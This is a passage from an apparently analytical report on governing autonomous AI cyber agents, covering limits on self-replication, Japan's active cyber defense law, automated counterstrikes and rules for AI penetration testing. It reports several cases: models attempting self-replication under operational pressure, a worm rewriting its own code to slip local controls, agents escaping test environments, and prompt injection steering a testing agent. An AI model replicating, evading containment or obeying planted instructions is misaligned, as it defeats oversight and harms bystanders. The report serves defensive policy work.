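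The agents in both experiments spread because people had told them to. Air and colleagues report that AISI measured a rise in models' replication ability from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. These findings are compatible, since a model might copy itself only when doing so helps with its task. That could easily be the case during an intrusion, for example if defenders are about to remove the agent.

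Copies could also change from one generation to the next. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can reproduce with variations and that selection improves them. It is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. An operator worried about such changes can require exact copies.

### Could a spreading agent cause a catastrophe?

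Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that self-replication makes losing control of a cyber agent far more dangerous than losing control of a physical weapon. A rogue agent needs no fuel, and it could spread copies around the world, divide its model among many machines and replace parts that defenders removed. States would probably build such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives them leverage. A small state might want an agent that retaliates automatically after its government has been cut off.

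Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They conceded that a model split across distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but they thought well-funded states could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. One is that autonomous agents are too fragile to survive without people. They reply that computers exchange data in well-defined formats, which are easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage without adapting. Those attacks show that a crude program can do great harm, but Dubber and Lazar's scenario also requires an agent that keeps working for a long time while people try to remove it. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested that.

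Another objection is that large models would be easy to notice. Dubber and Lazar respond that companies have failed to detect thefts of hundreds of gigabytes in time, and suggest that an agent could install its full model on only a few powerful machines. But a model has to keep running on an expensive processor that somebody pays for, whereas a stolen file only has to leave the network once. Air and colleagues add that few internet-facing servers have suitable processors, although they expect the number to grow.

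The last objection is that states could ban these agents. Dubber and Lazar expect a ban to fail because offensive tools are cheap, easy to deny, hard to inspect and prone to leaking. They also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent. They would rather have governments keep such agents away from proxy groups, improve defenses and maintain manual backups for essential services.

Experiments published since then make the spreading part of this scenario more plausible, but the claim that nobody could remove the agent afterwards is still speculative. A government doesn't have to settle that question before limiting its own agents, because a worm that defenders remove within a week can still close hospitals.

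### What each limit costs

A complete ban is easy to follow with a traditional worm, because the programmer leaves out the code that copies it. An agent with ordinary tools for moving files and starting programs may be able to copy itself without such code, so its operator would also have to keep the model's files out of the agent's reach. The ban would limit operators most in networks without an internet connection, like the one Stuxnet had to enter, where nobody outside can guide each step.

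If the officer must approve each new machine and the agent needs 60 of the shipbuilder's computers, spending three minutes on each request will take her three hours. A long espionage operation can usually accept that delay, but she must still read the sixtieth request carefully. The agent writes its own description of each machine and may get it wrong, whereas a fixed worm would identify every machine with the same test.

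The officer could instead approve the shipbuilder's whole network once. That approval would not cover routes through outsiders' networks, so the agent would have to stop and ask when it reached the contractor's network. A fixed worm can check each machine against a list of the shipbuilder's machines and stop if it isn't listed. An agent may interpret the list loosely, so a separate program has to enforce it.

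A limit on the number of copies has to apply to the total, because letting each copy install three more produced the 363 in the earlier example. With a total limit of 20, each copy would have to get one of 20 permits from the operator's server before installing another. The operation might use up its permits before finding the designs, and a copy that loses its connection to the server couldn't spread at all.

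The faster an agent spreads, the shorter its expiry time has to be. At Slammer's initial rate, even a one-hour expiry would have been useless. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, each new copy took a little under an hour. If every copy made another one each hour, one agent would become 4,096 during a 12-hour night. If only a third of the attempts succeeded, there would be about 30 agents. With a two-hour expiry for the whole operation, there would be at most four, and the officer would have to renew her permission before they could continue.

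A fixed worm's date check doesn't change, so the expiry works as long as the computer's clock is right. An expiry date is less reliable in an adaptive agent. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around local security controls, without being instructed to improve itself. An agent with administrator rights could remove its own date check or change the clock. Guan and colleagues concluded that containment controls must be where the agent can't reach them, which in their laboratory was the software that ran the virtual machines.

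An operator has no such protected layer on the shipbuilder's computers. The closest substitute is to keep the model on the operator's own server and install only small programs that pass on the model's commands. If the server shuts down or the permission expires, those programs receive no new commands and can delete themselves. This doesn't work in a network without an outside connection. If a government has a strong enough reason to enter such a network, a fixed program with a narrow function is safer than an agent, because reviewers can test it much more thoroughly beforehand.

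### Does any rule restrict self-propagation?

No published state policy or international agreement appears to restrict cyber tools specifically because they spread by themselves. Neither the White House memorandum on private companies nor the December draft from the weapons talks has a separate rule on self-propagation.

More general laws cover some of the harm. In wartime, states may not carry out attacks whose effects they can't limit as the law requires, which would rule out many destructive worms. In 2023, two ICRC advisers applied this idea in rules for civilian hackers, which tell them not to use malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately. A tool that spreads widely but only copies files would probably not break that rule. A US court convicted Morris under a computer crime law in 1990, but such laws rarely restrain a government's own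 operations abroad.

Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that required stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer includes it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release. Even a strict company policy would do little about the publicly available models in these experiments, because anyone can run them without the developer's permission.

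A government can restrict its own agents without a treaty or verification by other states. It would give up some speed that its rivals might keep. But it has a selfish reason for restraint, since a worm can spread back to the country that launched it. NotPetya, apparently a Russian military operation, also hit companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft.

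## May a state let software strike back beyond its own networks?

A state can reasonably let software block attacks on its own networks without human approval, but a person should approve any action that changes or disables a machine abroad. International law doesn't prohibit an automatic response, but it sets conditions, and software can't yet make the most important judgments they require, such as which state is behind an attack and how much harm to a bystander is acceptable.

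Defenders still have a stronger case for automation than the intruders discussed in earlier sections, because defenders must respond at a time the attacker chooses.

### From blocking to disabling

Active cyber defense is defense that goes beyond blocking attacks. Suppose someone is attacking a Japanese railway company, and the attack comes from a computer in a clinic in another country. An intruder took over that computer last month, and the clinic's staff have no idea. Japan's government could respond in several ways:

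- **Block the traffic.** The railway's software refuses everything from the clinic's address. The clinic hardly notices.
- **Collect information abroad.** Officers enter the clinic's computer to find out who controls it. This is an espionage operation, although its purpose is defensive.
- **Take over the attacker's server.** Officers seize the machine that sends the orders, so the clinic's computer and others like it stop receiving them.
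- **Remove the malware.** Officers delete the intruder's program from the clinic's computer and leave everything else alone.
- **Disable the source.** Officers shut down the clinic's computer, which ends the attack and perhaps the day's appointments.

Blocking rarely needs a decision for each case. Filters and antivirus programs have done it for decades under rules that an administrator set beforehand. The other responses usually need a person's approval, but who gives it varies. Japan normally requires permission from an independent commission before officials neutralize a server. In the United States, federal investigators need a judge's warrant to delete malware from other people's computers, and companies in the new White House program need written approval from officials. The US armed forces act under mostly secret rules. A company that hacks back on its own initiative may break cybercrime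 laws and invite further attacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026).

### What Snowden said about MonsterMind

The best-known proposal to remove the person altogether is MonsterMind, a program that the US government has never confirmed. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secrets in 2013, described it in an interview that Wired published in August 2014. He said the program would watch internet traffic for patterns that indicated an attack. It would block the attack from entering the country, as earlier programs could, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", in Wired's words, quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*.

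The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports that Wired described the program as "in the works". It may therefore never have operated. Latin Post's *Snowden* (2014) notes that Snowden gave little detail about the kind of counterattack the program could launch, that he had left the agency more than a year earlier, and that the NSA did not comment to Wired. The interview is reasonable evidence that somebody at the NSA wanted such a system, but poor evidence that the agency built one.

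Snowden's main objection, which applies whether or not it did, is that a counterstrike could hit the wrong country, because attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent third countries. He gave the example of someone in China who makes an attack appear to come from Russia: "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

An address can mislead a defender in two ways. In some simple floods of traffic, the attacker doesn't need a reply and can put a false return address on every message. Most intrusions do need replies, so the attacker works through someone else's machine that they control, like the clinic's. The address is then correct, but its owner is innocent. Better tracing helps with the first problem but not the second.

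Snowden also objected that the NSA would first have to get secret access to private communications entering the United States. Limiting that access would protect privacy, but a system that monitors less traffic makes more mistakes about where an attack began.

### Who may neutralize a server under Japan's laws

Japan has chosen a system in which people decide whether to strike back. Its government has a practical reason to consider acting abroad, since 99.4 percent of the attack-related traffic that the police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, according to *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), the Cabinet Secretariat's official overview of the legislation. However, these addresses show only where the last machine in each chain was, and the attacker may have been somewhere else.

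Japan's parliament passed two laws in May 2025, and the power to neutralize servers took effect on October 1, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. The police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, may now enter a hostile server and stop it from being used in an attack. According to The Record, they may act before any malicious activity has taken place, and the threat doesn't have to amount to an armed attack.

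Only police officers whom the head of Japan's National Police Agency has designated for their skills may use the new police power. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the bill, an officer must have found attack traffic, or traffic she suspects is part of an attack, and there must be an urgent need to act because serious harm to life, health or property could follow. She can then act on the machine involved or order its administrator to fix the problem.

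Phoning the clinic's administrator would often be the best response. A Japanese order has no legal force abroad, but most clinics would gladly unplug an infected computer.

In Japan, the police are to deal with most attacks, and the military joins them in grave cases that affect national security, according to Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* (2026). Many of the targets are expected to be abroad, according to the National Security Council's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), a guideline on these operations. Its typical case is a campaign in which one attacker repeatedly targets particular organizations or industries with particular methods. The council, chaired by the prime minister, deliberates on the policy for responding to such a campaign. To act against a machine abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister.

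Final permission comes from the Active Cyber Defence Oversight Commission, an independent body headed by Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court. The commission is the main protection for the clinic, but only if somebody has told its members that the machine belongs to a clinic. They may not know this when they approve a policy for a whole campaign, because such a policy can cover servers that nobody has found yet.

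In urgent cases, officers may act without the commission's explicit approval, according to Dark Reading, but must inform it afterwards. This exception removes the outside review, though a trained officer still makes the decision. It could become the normal procedure, because the law already requires an urgent need before an officer may act at all, and attacks by AI agents will make more cases look too urgent to wait for the commission's approval. The commission could guard against this by publishing how often officers use the exception, which would not reveal any operation.

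Japan can already disable foreign servers, but it does not yet have one of its main tools for identifying the right ones. The government's new powers to collect and act on communications data do not begin until November 23, 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Analysts will then look for threats in data such as addresses and traffic patterns, without reading the content of messages, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* explains. Until then, officers depend more on reports from companies and foreign governments.

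Pressure to use the power is growing. In late October 2026, the Japanese government announced that it would disable computers used in attacks (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, 2026). In November, after breaches at dozens of companies and government agencies, it announced an emergency package (SecurityWeek, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). As of early December, there appear to be no public reports of Japan neutralizing a foreign server.

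### A malware removal that a court approved first

A court can review an operation before software carries it out thousands of times, as an American case shows. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a spying program called PlugX from more than 4,200 computers in the United States. The department attributed the program to hackers working for the Chinese government.

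The French security firm Sekoia had gained control of an internet address that machines infected with PlugX contacted for orders, and found that the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't affect the computers' other functions, then obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, starting in August 2024. The owners learned about the removal afterwards from their internet providers.

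The judge approved a single action on a class of machines, without a list of their owners. That was acceptable because a mistake would have done little harm, as a computer without PlugX has no program that would obey the command. Waiting for a warrant also added little harm, since the infections had existed for years. A judge couldn't have reviewed an attack in progress in the same way.

An American warrant doesn't give anyone authority over a computer in Portugal, so Sekoia offered the removal to other countries and let their authorities decide whether to use it. Such consent avoids most of the legal problems of acting abroad, and a government can seek it in advance through agreements with its allies.

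### Countermeasures and necessity

A government that disables a foreign computer without consent may need a legal justification. *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi, 2025), written for a research institute of Japan's defense ministry, assesses Japan's active cyber defense measures under international law. The measures don't rely on the right of self-defense, which requires an armed attack. States with a broad view of sovereignty could regard them as violations of sovereignty, but Yamaguchi thinks Japan could justify them as countermeasures or by pleading necessity.

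A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. Necessity excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The Articles on State Responsibility contain the conditions for both, as well as rules on attribution.

| Question | Countermeasure | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be responsible for the attack? | A state, through its own conduct or its failure to stop others when it had a duty to | Nobody in particular, so it can cover attacks by criminals or unknown people |
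| Must the victim give notice? | It must demand that the violation stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate; it may skip the last two if the matter is urgent | No set procedure |
| How much harm may the response do? | An amount in proportion to the injury and the rights at stake | No serious damage to an essential interest of the affected states |
| Must it be reversible? | As far as possible | No separate rule, but the excuse ends with the danger |
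| Does it excuse harm to a third state's rights? | No | Yes, within the limits above |

Governments dispute some of the legal limits on countermeasures. The UK's attorney general said in 2018 that a state doesn't always have to give notice before taking a countermeasure, since a warning could reveal secret methods.

Suppose Japan correctly concludes that a foreign intelligence service is attacking the railway through the clinic. Japan could justify an operation against that service's own servers as a countermeasure. It couldn't justify shutting down the clinic's computer that way unless the clinic's country knew about the attack and failed in a duty to stop it. Otherwise that country has done nothing wrong, and Japan would have to plead necessity. That plea fails if another response would have worked, such as blocking the clinic's address at the railway.

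A state that takes a countermeasure against the wrong country has itself broken international law, even if its mistake was honest.

### Which of these judgments could software make?

Software is good at judging what a machine is doing. It can confirm that the clinic's computer is sending attack traffic and end the response when the traffic stops. It can warn the clinic and the national computer emergency team. It can also check that a command to undo the action exists and worked in tests.

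Proportionality is harder for software to assess. A program can compare the number of computers disabled in each country, but the legal test also concerns the rights at stake. Fifty computers might handle holiday bookings in one country and ambulance calls in the other.

Network data alone usually cannot show which state is responsible for an attack. Analysts combine technical traces with intelligence from other sources, which may take weeks. An agent with access to all that intelligence might help them, but the attack would probably be over before the agent could produce a defensible answer.

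People can make some judgments before an attack. Yamaguchi recommends staged response plans for different scenarios, tests to keep the effects within the intended limits, and enough public disclosure to justify the action to other countries. Under such a plan, ministers could decide in advance that the railway's signals are an essential interest, and software could apply that decision during an attack. But they couldn't decide in advance whether disabling a particular clinic's computer is acceptable, because they wouldn't know it would be involved.

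### What the United States has promised

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published by the White House in March 2026, promises to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". The strategy doesn't define "disruption" or mention who must approve an agent's actions. It also promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks", which is hard to do without acting on other people's networks.

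The strategy has five pages of substance, and officials called it intentionally high-level, according to Digital Watch's *The US releases national cyber strategy, prioritising offense and AI*. The White House promised to follow it with more detailed guidance. The first steps were mainly defensive. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross announced state pilot programs, including one for water systems in Texas, and an interagency group to fight cybercrime, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross Highlights Next Steps for National Cyber Strategy*. The August program for private companies also built on the strategy. In early September, DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to release its own strategy, which would emphasize offensive operations and AI.

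An Army Cyber Command task force set up in April trains AI agents in a sealed test environment and then lets them work on the Army's own network, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none had yet strayed and that he wanted to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He said the command's missions for the agents include attacking networks, but that all work "right now" has a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Neither article mentions an agent that has disrupted a foreign network.

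### Is a person too slow?

American commanders stress the need for speed. In ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who leads the Air Force's cyber command, says that AI agents compress work that once took months or years into "minutes and seconds", and that defenses must "move just as fast". If thousands of agents attack at once, no staff can consider each attack.

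He is right about defense at home. The railway needs the attack to stop reaching its signals within seconds, and blocking achieves that. Disabling the clinic's computer adds less than it seems to, because the attacker can move to another hijacked machine with almost no effort. The main exception is a server that controls a fast-spreading attack on many victims, because shutting it down could protect people who have no defenses of their own.

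Software that strikes back abroad would also make many errors. The Army's monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, but that figure doesn't show how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a system with a 90 percent detection rate examines a million connections, of which 100 are attacks, and wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the harmless ones. It catches 90 attacks and flags about 200 innocent connections, so more than two thirds of its responses are mistakes. An administrator can unblock 200 connections in an afternoon, but disabling 200 innocent foreign computers could start a diplomatic crisis. Even when an attack is real, there is still the question of who controls the attacking computer.

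An attacker can also cause such a mistake on purpose. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) reports Snowden's fear that one person could provoke an automatic strike on an uninvolved country, which might then retaliate. Someone who wants to harm the clinic would only have to attack the railway from the clinic's computer to make Japan strike back at it. They could try different signals until one set off the response.

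Human analysts fall for deception too. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained planted clues that pointed to North Korean hackers, and some researchers initially believed them. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. But nobody had launched a counterattack, so the analysts had time to discover the deception.

Two automated systems could also keep responding to each other. Suppose each takes ten seconds to react and, to be safe, disables twice as many machines as it has just lost. If the first strike hits one machine by mistake, the thirteenth, two minutes later, hits 4,096. Even if each system disables only as many as it lost, the exchange disables 360 machines in an hour, though each response looks proportionate. A similar but harmless loop occurred in 2011, when two booksellers' programs on Amazon each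 set a price based on the other's and raised the price of a biology book above $23 million.

This danger is still hypothetical in cyberspace, since no government has publicly acknowledged a system that strikes back automatically. It is also fairly easy to avoid, because either country alone can end the exchange by making its system wait for a person's decision after the first response.

### Automatic at home, approved abroad

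The obvious compromise is to let software act on its own within a state's networks but require a person's approval for any action beyond them. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to do the first part, carrying out defensive actions automatically through tools already on the Army's network, such as antivirus software. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that the Army asked for adjustable thresholds for how confident the system must be before it acts, a record of every action, an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds.

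These are sensible safeguards, and "undo" is the most important, because at home the defender has the access and authority to repair its mistakes. It often has neither abroad. If Japan disables the clinic's computer and it doesn't restart, Japanese officers can't go in to fix it.

Automatic action can also do harm when a state limits it to its own networks. An attacker who can't break into the railway might fake an attack from the company that supplies its signal data. If the railway's software then cuts off that company, the trains stop anyway. The administrator should therefore list the connections that software must never cut without human approval. The agents themselves may also be open to attack. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned that vulnerable agents could leave the network more exposed than before.

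Ownership and consent are better tests of what counts as "home" than the border. The railway may keep its timetable on a rented server in Ireland, and it can let software act there if its contract with the provider allows that. A stranger's computer in Tokyo needs the same human approval as the clinic's, because its owner has agreed to nothing. Blocking can also cause harm abroad. One cloud address may serve thousands of customers, so blocking it for the whole country could cut off many foreign businesses even though the software acts only on home networks.

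Defenders lose less under this compromise than it appears, because they can do a lot without leaving their own networks. According to The Vanguard USA, the Army plans to use agents to lure intruders away from its most valuable systems and toward decoys, so that attackers waste their AI budget on the decoys. Decoys also reveal an intruder's methods, so officers would have less to learn by entering the clinic's computer.

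Pressure to relax a rule requiring approval abroad will still grow as agents build up good records at home. Eubank's plan to loosen controls as agents improve is reasonable for work on the Army's own network, where people can check what the agents did and correct it. But correctly blocking 10,000 attacks shows only that an agent can recognize an attack, not that it can tell whose computer the attack is coming from or what that person will lose if the computer stops.

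## What can be learned from the rules for AI penetration testing?

The rules for penetration testing show how to turn a vague order into limits that software can enforce on an agent. They are much less useful for deciding whom an agent may attack, because they assume the network owner's permission, which a state breaking into a foreign network doesn't have.

In a penetration test, an organization hires testers to break into its own systems so it can fix the weaknesses they find. The testers use much the same methods as criminals and spies, so someone watching the traffic may not be able to tell them apart. GTG-1002's operators exploited this similarity when they told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms.

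### Permission and the criminal law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or going beyond the access one has. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to gain access to programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. Permission therefore separates a tester from a criminal, and it covers only the systems and actions the owner agreed to.

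Permission also has to come from someone entitled to give it. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired them, but county officials disputed its right to authorize a break-in at the county's building. Prosecutors dropped the charges several months later. The training organization SANS offers testers a worksheet for agreeing on rules with clients, partly to keep the testers out of prison.

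Both laws depend on what a person intended or knew, which makes them awkward to apply when an agent strays. If a tester's agent enters the wrong company's network while he is asleep, he may have neither intended the intrusion nor known about it. How courts would treat him is unsettled. The company might have a better chance of successfully suing him for carelessness than of seeing him convicted.

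### What the parties agree beforehand

Testers and clients usually write down their agreement as rules of engagement. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a template. The template predates language models by many years, but most of it would still make sense for an agent.

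Suppose the shipbuilder from the earlier examples hires a firm to test its design network. The rules would list the addresses the testers may attack and an "exclude list" of systems they may not, such as the computer that runs the dry dock's pumps. They would also list permitted and forbidden actions, including whether the testers may install or change files and what must be done with those files afterwards. Scarfone and colleagues want any ban worded so that it "leaves no room for interpretation". The rules would also set the hours for testing, perhaps evenings only, so that a slow server doesn't hold up the designers.

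The testers will end up with a list of the shipbuilder's weaknesses that would be useful to a real attacker, so the document must specify how they store, send and destroy their data. It names the people on both sides to call in an emergency, and the order in which to call them. It also states when testing must stop, for example if a test harms the network or the testers find a real intruder, and how it may resume. The leader of the test team and a senior manager at the shipbuilder sign the document.

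Testing a shared system requires more signatures. If the shipbuilder rents space on a hosting company's machine, it can't consent on behalf of the host or the other customers. Scarfone and colleagues propose that all parties sign the plan, and PTP (2024), a British testing firm, includes on its checklist whether "all parties" have authorized the test.

If the testers find the link to the maintenance contractor's network, they have to raise it with the shipbuilder's contact. Under the guide, they may depart from the rules only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the rules or is in command. But only the contractor can let them into its network.

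### Tests on live financial systems

Testing a bank's live systems is riskier than testing a copy, and the European Union has stricter rules for it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The testers imitate attackers who are likely to target that firm. TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank, explains how to run these tests.

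A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the security staff who are supposed to detect it don't. The regulator must approve the scope, and the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The leader of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens important services. Testers need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and the firm must ensure that outside suppliers take part if their systems are included.

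This kind of test resembles a long state operation more closely than an ordinary test does, because the defenders do not know about it and the systems matter to the public. However, someone inside the target knows what the testers are doing and can stop them.

### What changes when the tester is an agent

A traditional testing tool does roughly the same thing each time, so a client can learn what to expect from a list of the tools. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that agents remove three kinds of predictability: nobody can list an agent's possible actions in advance, its effects are open-ended, and people with little training can use it.

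Older tools sometimes lacked one of these three kinds of predictability. A network scanner can have unpredictable effects in a power plant, for example, but few people have access to the plant, and the rules of engagement limit where they scan. Metasploit made attacks available to far more people, but its operator still chose each target. Happe and colleagues think limits like these can make up for one missing kind, but not when all three are missing.

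An agent can also follow instructions planted in the systems it is testing. In this attack, called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, and the model treats them as if its operator had written them. Happe and colleagues give the example of a website containing instructions for a visiting agent to attack another site. A human tester would dismiss such a message, but an agent might act on it, so the rules for agents need a limit that holds even when a prompt injection succeeds.

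The main reason to distinguish instructions from enforcement is that a hidden message can cause a model to ignore an instruction such as "do not enter the contractor's network", while a firewall would still block the contractor's addresses. Models also differ widely in how well they follow written limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) found a gap of 35.6 percentage points between two Claude models. In July 2026, companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into real organizations.

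Some vendors build their products around this distinction. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* puts "structural" controls in code outside the model's decision-making, such as a network rule that lets the agent reach only addresses in scope. Instructions are still useful for choices that a network rule can't express, such as which of two permitted servers to try first.

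### From a vague sentence to an enforceable scope

The shipbuilder's first draft might read, "Test our design systems, but don't disrupt anything." A human tester would ask which systems count and what "disrupt" means. An agent might ask too, or it might decide without asking that the contractor's server is a design system because it contains drawings.

A better draft would be: "Test the 20 design servers at night, except the one we share with our contractor, and don't change or delete files." A person could follow this, but software still needs the addresses, the time zone and a definition of "change". The final version might look like this:

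| Scope entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Addresses 10.20.4.10 to 10.20.4.29 | A firewall blocks the agent's connections to anything else |
| Excluded: 10.20.4.15, shared with the contractor | The firewall blocks this address and the link to the contractor from all the test servers |
| June 7 to 18, from 22:00 to 05:00 local time | The firewall closes every connection at 05:00 |
| At most five requests per second | A program between the agent and the servers holds back the rest |
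| No changing or deleting files | The same program rejects commands that write or delete |
| Copy only the dummy engine file | The shipbuilder keeps real designs off the servers during the test |

The agent can now attack 19 servers, and the shipbuilder doesn't have to trust its reading of "design systems".

The controls have to be on equipment that the agent isn't allowed to attack. Suppose the shipbuilder had tried to prevent deletions by giving the agent an account that can only read files. The test is meant to find out whether an intruder can get more rights than that, so this limit would fail if the agent succeeded. A firewall on one of the 19 servers has the same weakness.

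The ban on writing will also cause the agent to miss weaknesses that a criminal would find, because many break-ins involve placing a small file on the target. The shipbuilder could allow writing in one temporary folder, or let the agent try its riskier attacks on a copy of the servers. Scarfone and colleagues recommend using duplicates to reduce risk, though a copy may differ from the real system in important ways.

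No entry in the table fully covers the rule "don't disrupt anything", because even a permitted request can crash an old server. The shipbuilder can measure how quickly each server responds and have the test stop automatically when one slows down. Stopping the test may prevent a second crash more often than it prevents the first.

A scope file can have a precise format and still contain vague limits, as the documentation for one product, AEGIS, shows. The sample scope file in *Scope and safety* lists permitted and excluded site names, a limit of five requests per second, the person who signed and an expiry date. The documentation describes a single checkpoint that every request must pass through. But the sample puts its ban on destructive actions in a free-text notes field, where software can't enforce it unless somebody also turns it into a rule. The sample also permits every site whose name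 ends in a certain way, which could include a site that the client adds later and never considered.

### Approvals, records and a responsible person

Some steps need a decision that nobody can write into a scope file. Suppose the agent finds a weakness in one of the 19 servers, but exploiting it could corrupt the server's database. The program between the agent and the server can hold the command and show a tester what would run and where. The tester calls the shipbuilder, learns that the last backup failed, and rejects the command.

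The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS), from the software security foundation OWASP, requires a human decision before any irreversible action, and safe behavior by default if the decision doesn't come in time. In the example, the command would not run if the tester were at lunch. The standard also requires the agent to consult a person when it is uncertain about the scope. This requirement is weaker, because an agent that is wrongly certain about the contractor's server won't ask.

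Good records are easier to keep for an agent than for a person. Scarfone and colleagues want a log of the time, the tester's name, the source and target machines, the tool and the command. They note that testers who keep this log by hand lose time and make mistakes. The program that checks an agent's commands can record every one. The agent must not be able to edit the log. OWASP's standard requires tamper-evident logs at its lowest tier, but it does not require a log kept separate from the agent until the second tier.

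OWASP also wants a record of the agent's reasoning. This can help an investigator, but Happe and colleagues warn that a language model may invent a justification after it has acted. If the log shows that the agent deleted a table but the agent says it only read the table, the investigator should rely on the log.

Each entry should name the person who launched the agent as the tester. Happe and colleagues argue that users remain responsible for the foreseeable actions of an agent they delegate work to, unless someone has hidden something malicious in the model or the tool. They find the toolmaker's position harder to judge. Suppose a toolmaker builds the best safeguards available, and a year later a user connects a more capable model that gets around them in a way nobody could have predicted. The toolmaker helped cause the damage, but on many ethical views it would be unfair to blame it.

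The user who changed the model without testing it again seems a better candidate. The rules of engagement should therefore name the exact model version, just as they name the testers, and require approval for a new version. Users can't always control the version, because a provider may update the model on its own. OWASP's second tier requires platforms to track model changes, repeat their safety tests and notify customers.

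### Who checks the AI testers?

These standards and most of the practice they cover are new. A survey by CREST, an international body that accredits security testing firms, found that 69 percent of penetration testing providers already use AI (Simpson, 2026). According to CREST, only 9 percent reported autonomous, agent-based testing, and the most common uses of AI were writing reports and scanning for weaknesses. Firms still relied heavily on people for the riskier stages.

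OWASP's standard, *APTS*, is the more detailed of the two main efforts, with 173 requirements in three tiers. The first 72 are meant to ensure that a platform stays in scope, stops immediately when told to and leaves a record. The standard was still at version 0.1.0 when OWASP last updated the list in April 2026. No body certifies compliance, and a vendor may assess itself. But a client can make individual requirements binding on a vendor by copying them into a contract.

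OWASP's standard makes awareness of systems shared by several customers a "should", while most of its other rules on scope are a "must". This weakness is especially relevant to bystanders, because a platform could apparently comply without checking whether a target's server also hosts other businesses.

CREST offers the outside check that OWASP's standard lacks. Since July 28, 2026, firms have been able to apply for accreditation in AI-enabled penetration testing, which is meant to show that their use of AI is "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised", according to CREST's *AI Hub*. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* explains that the accreditation is optional, but that accredited firms are subject to CREST's complaints and disciplinary process. The first ten companies have since received it, according to Infosecurity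 Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. CREST lists its requirements for AI in threat-led testing, the kind DORA prescribes, as "coming soon".

Happe and colleagues want regulators to require human oversight of agents through existing laws for regulated firms, such as DORA. They concede that this won't affect criminals. But a vendor that wants to sell to banks would have to build in approval steps, and its other customers would probably get them too.

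Bug bounty programs fit these rules less well. In these programs, an organization offers rewards to outsiders who report weaknesses, often without knowing in advance who they are, so nobody there has checked the agent's firewall. Agents can also submit more reports than the organization can handle. Happe and colleagues describe how cURL, a widely used networking tool, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, when the share of valid reports had fallen from 15 to 5 percent. The quality later improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good reports. Open invitations suited a limited number of human testers, but they may need limits on the volume of reports when each tester can run a hundred agents.

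### What a state can copy

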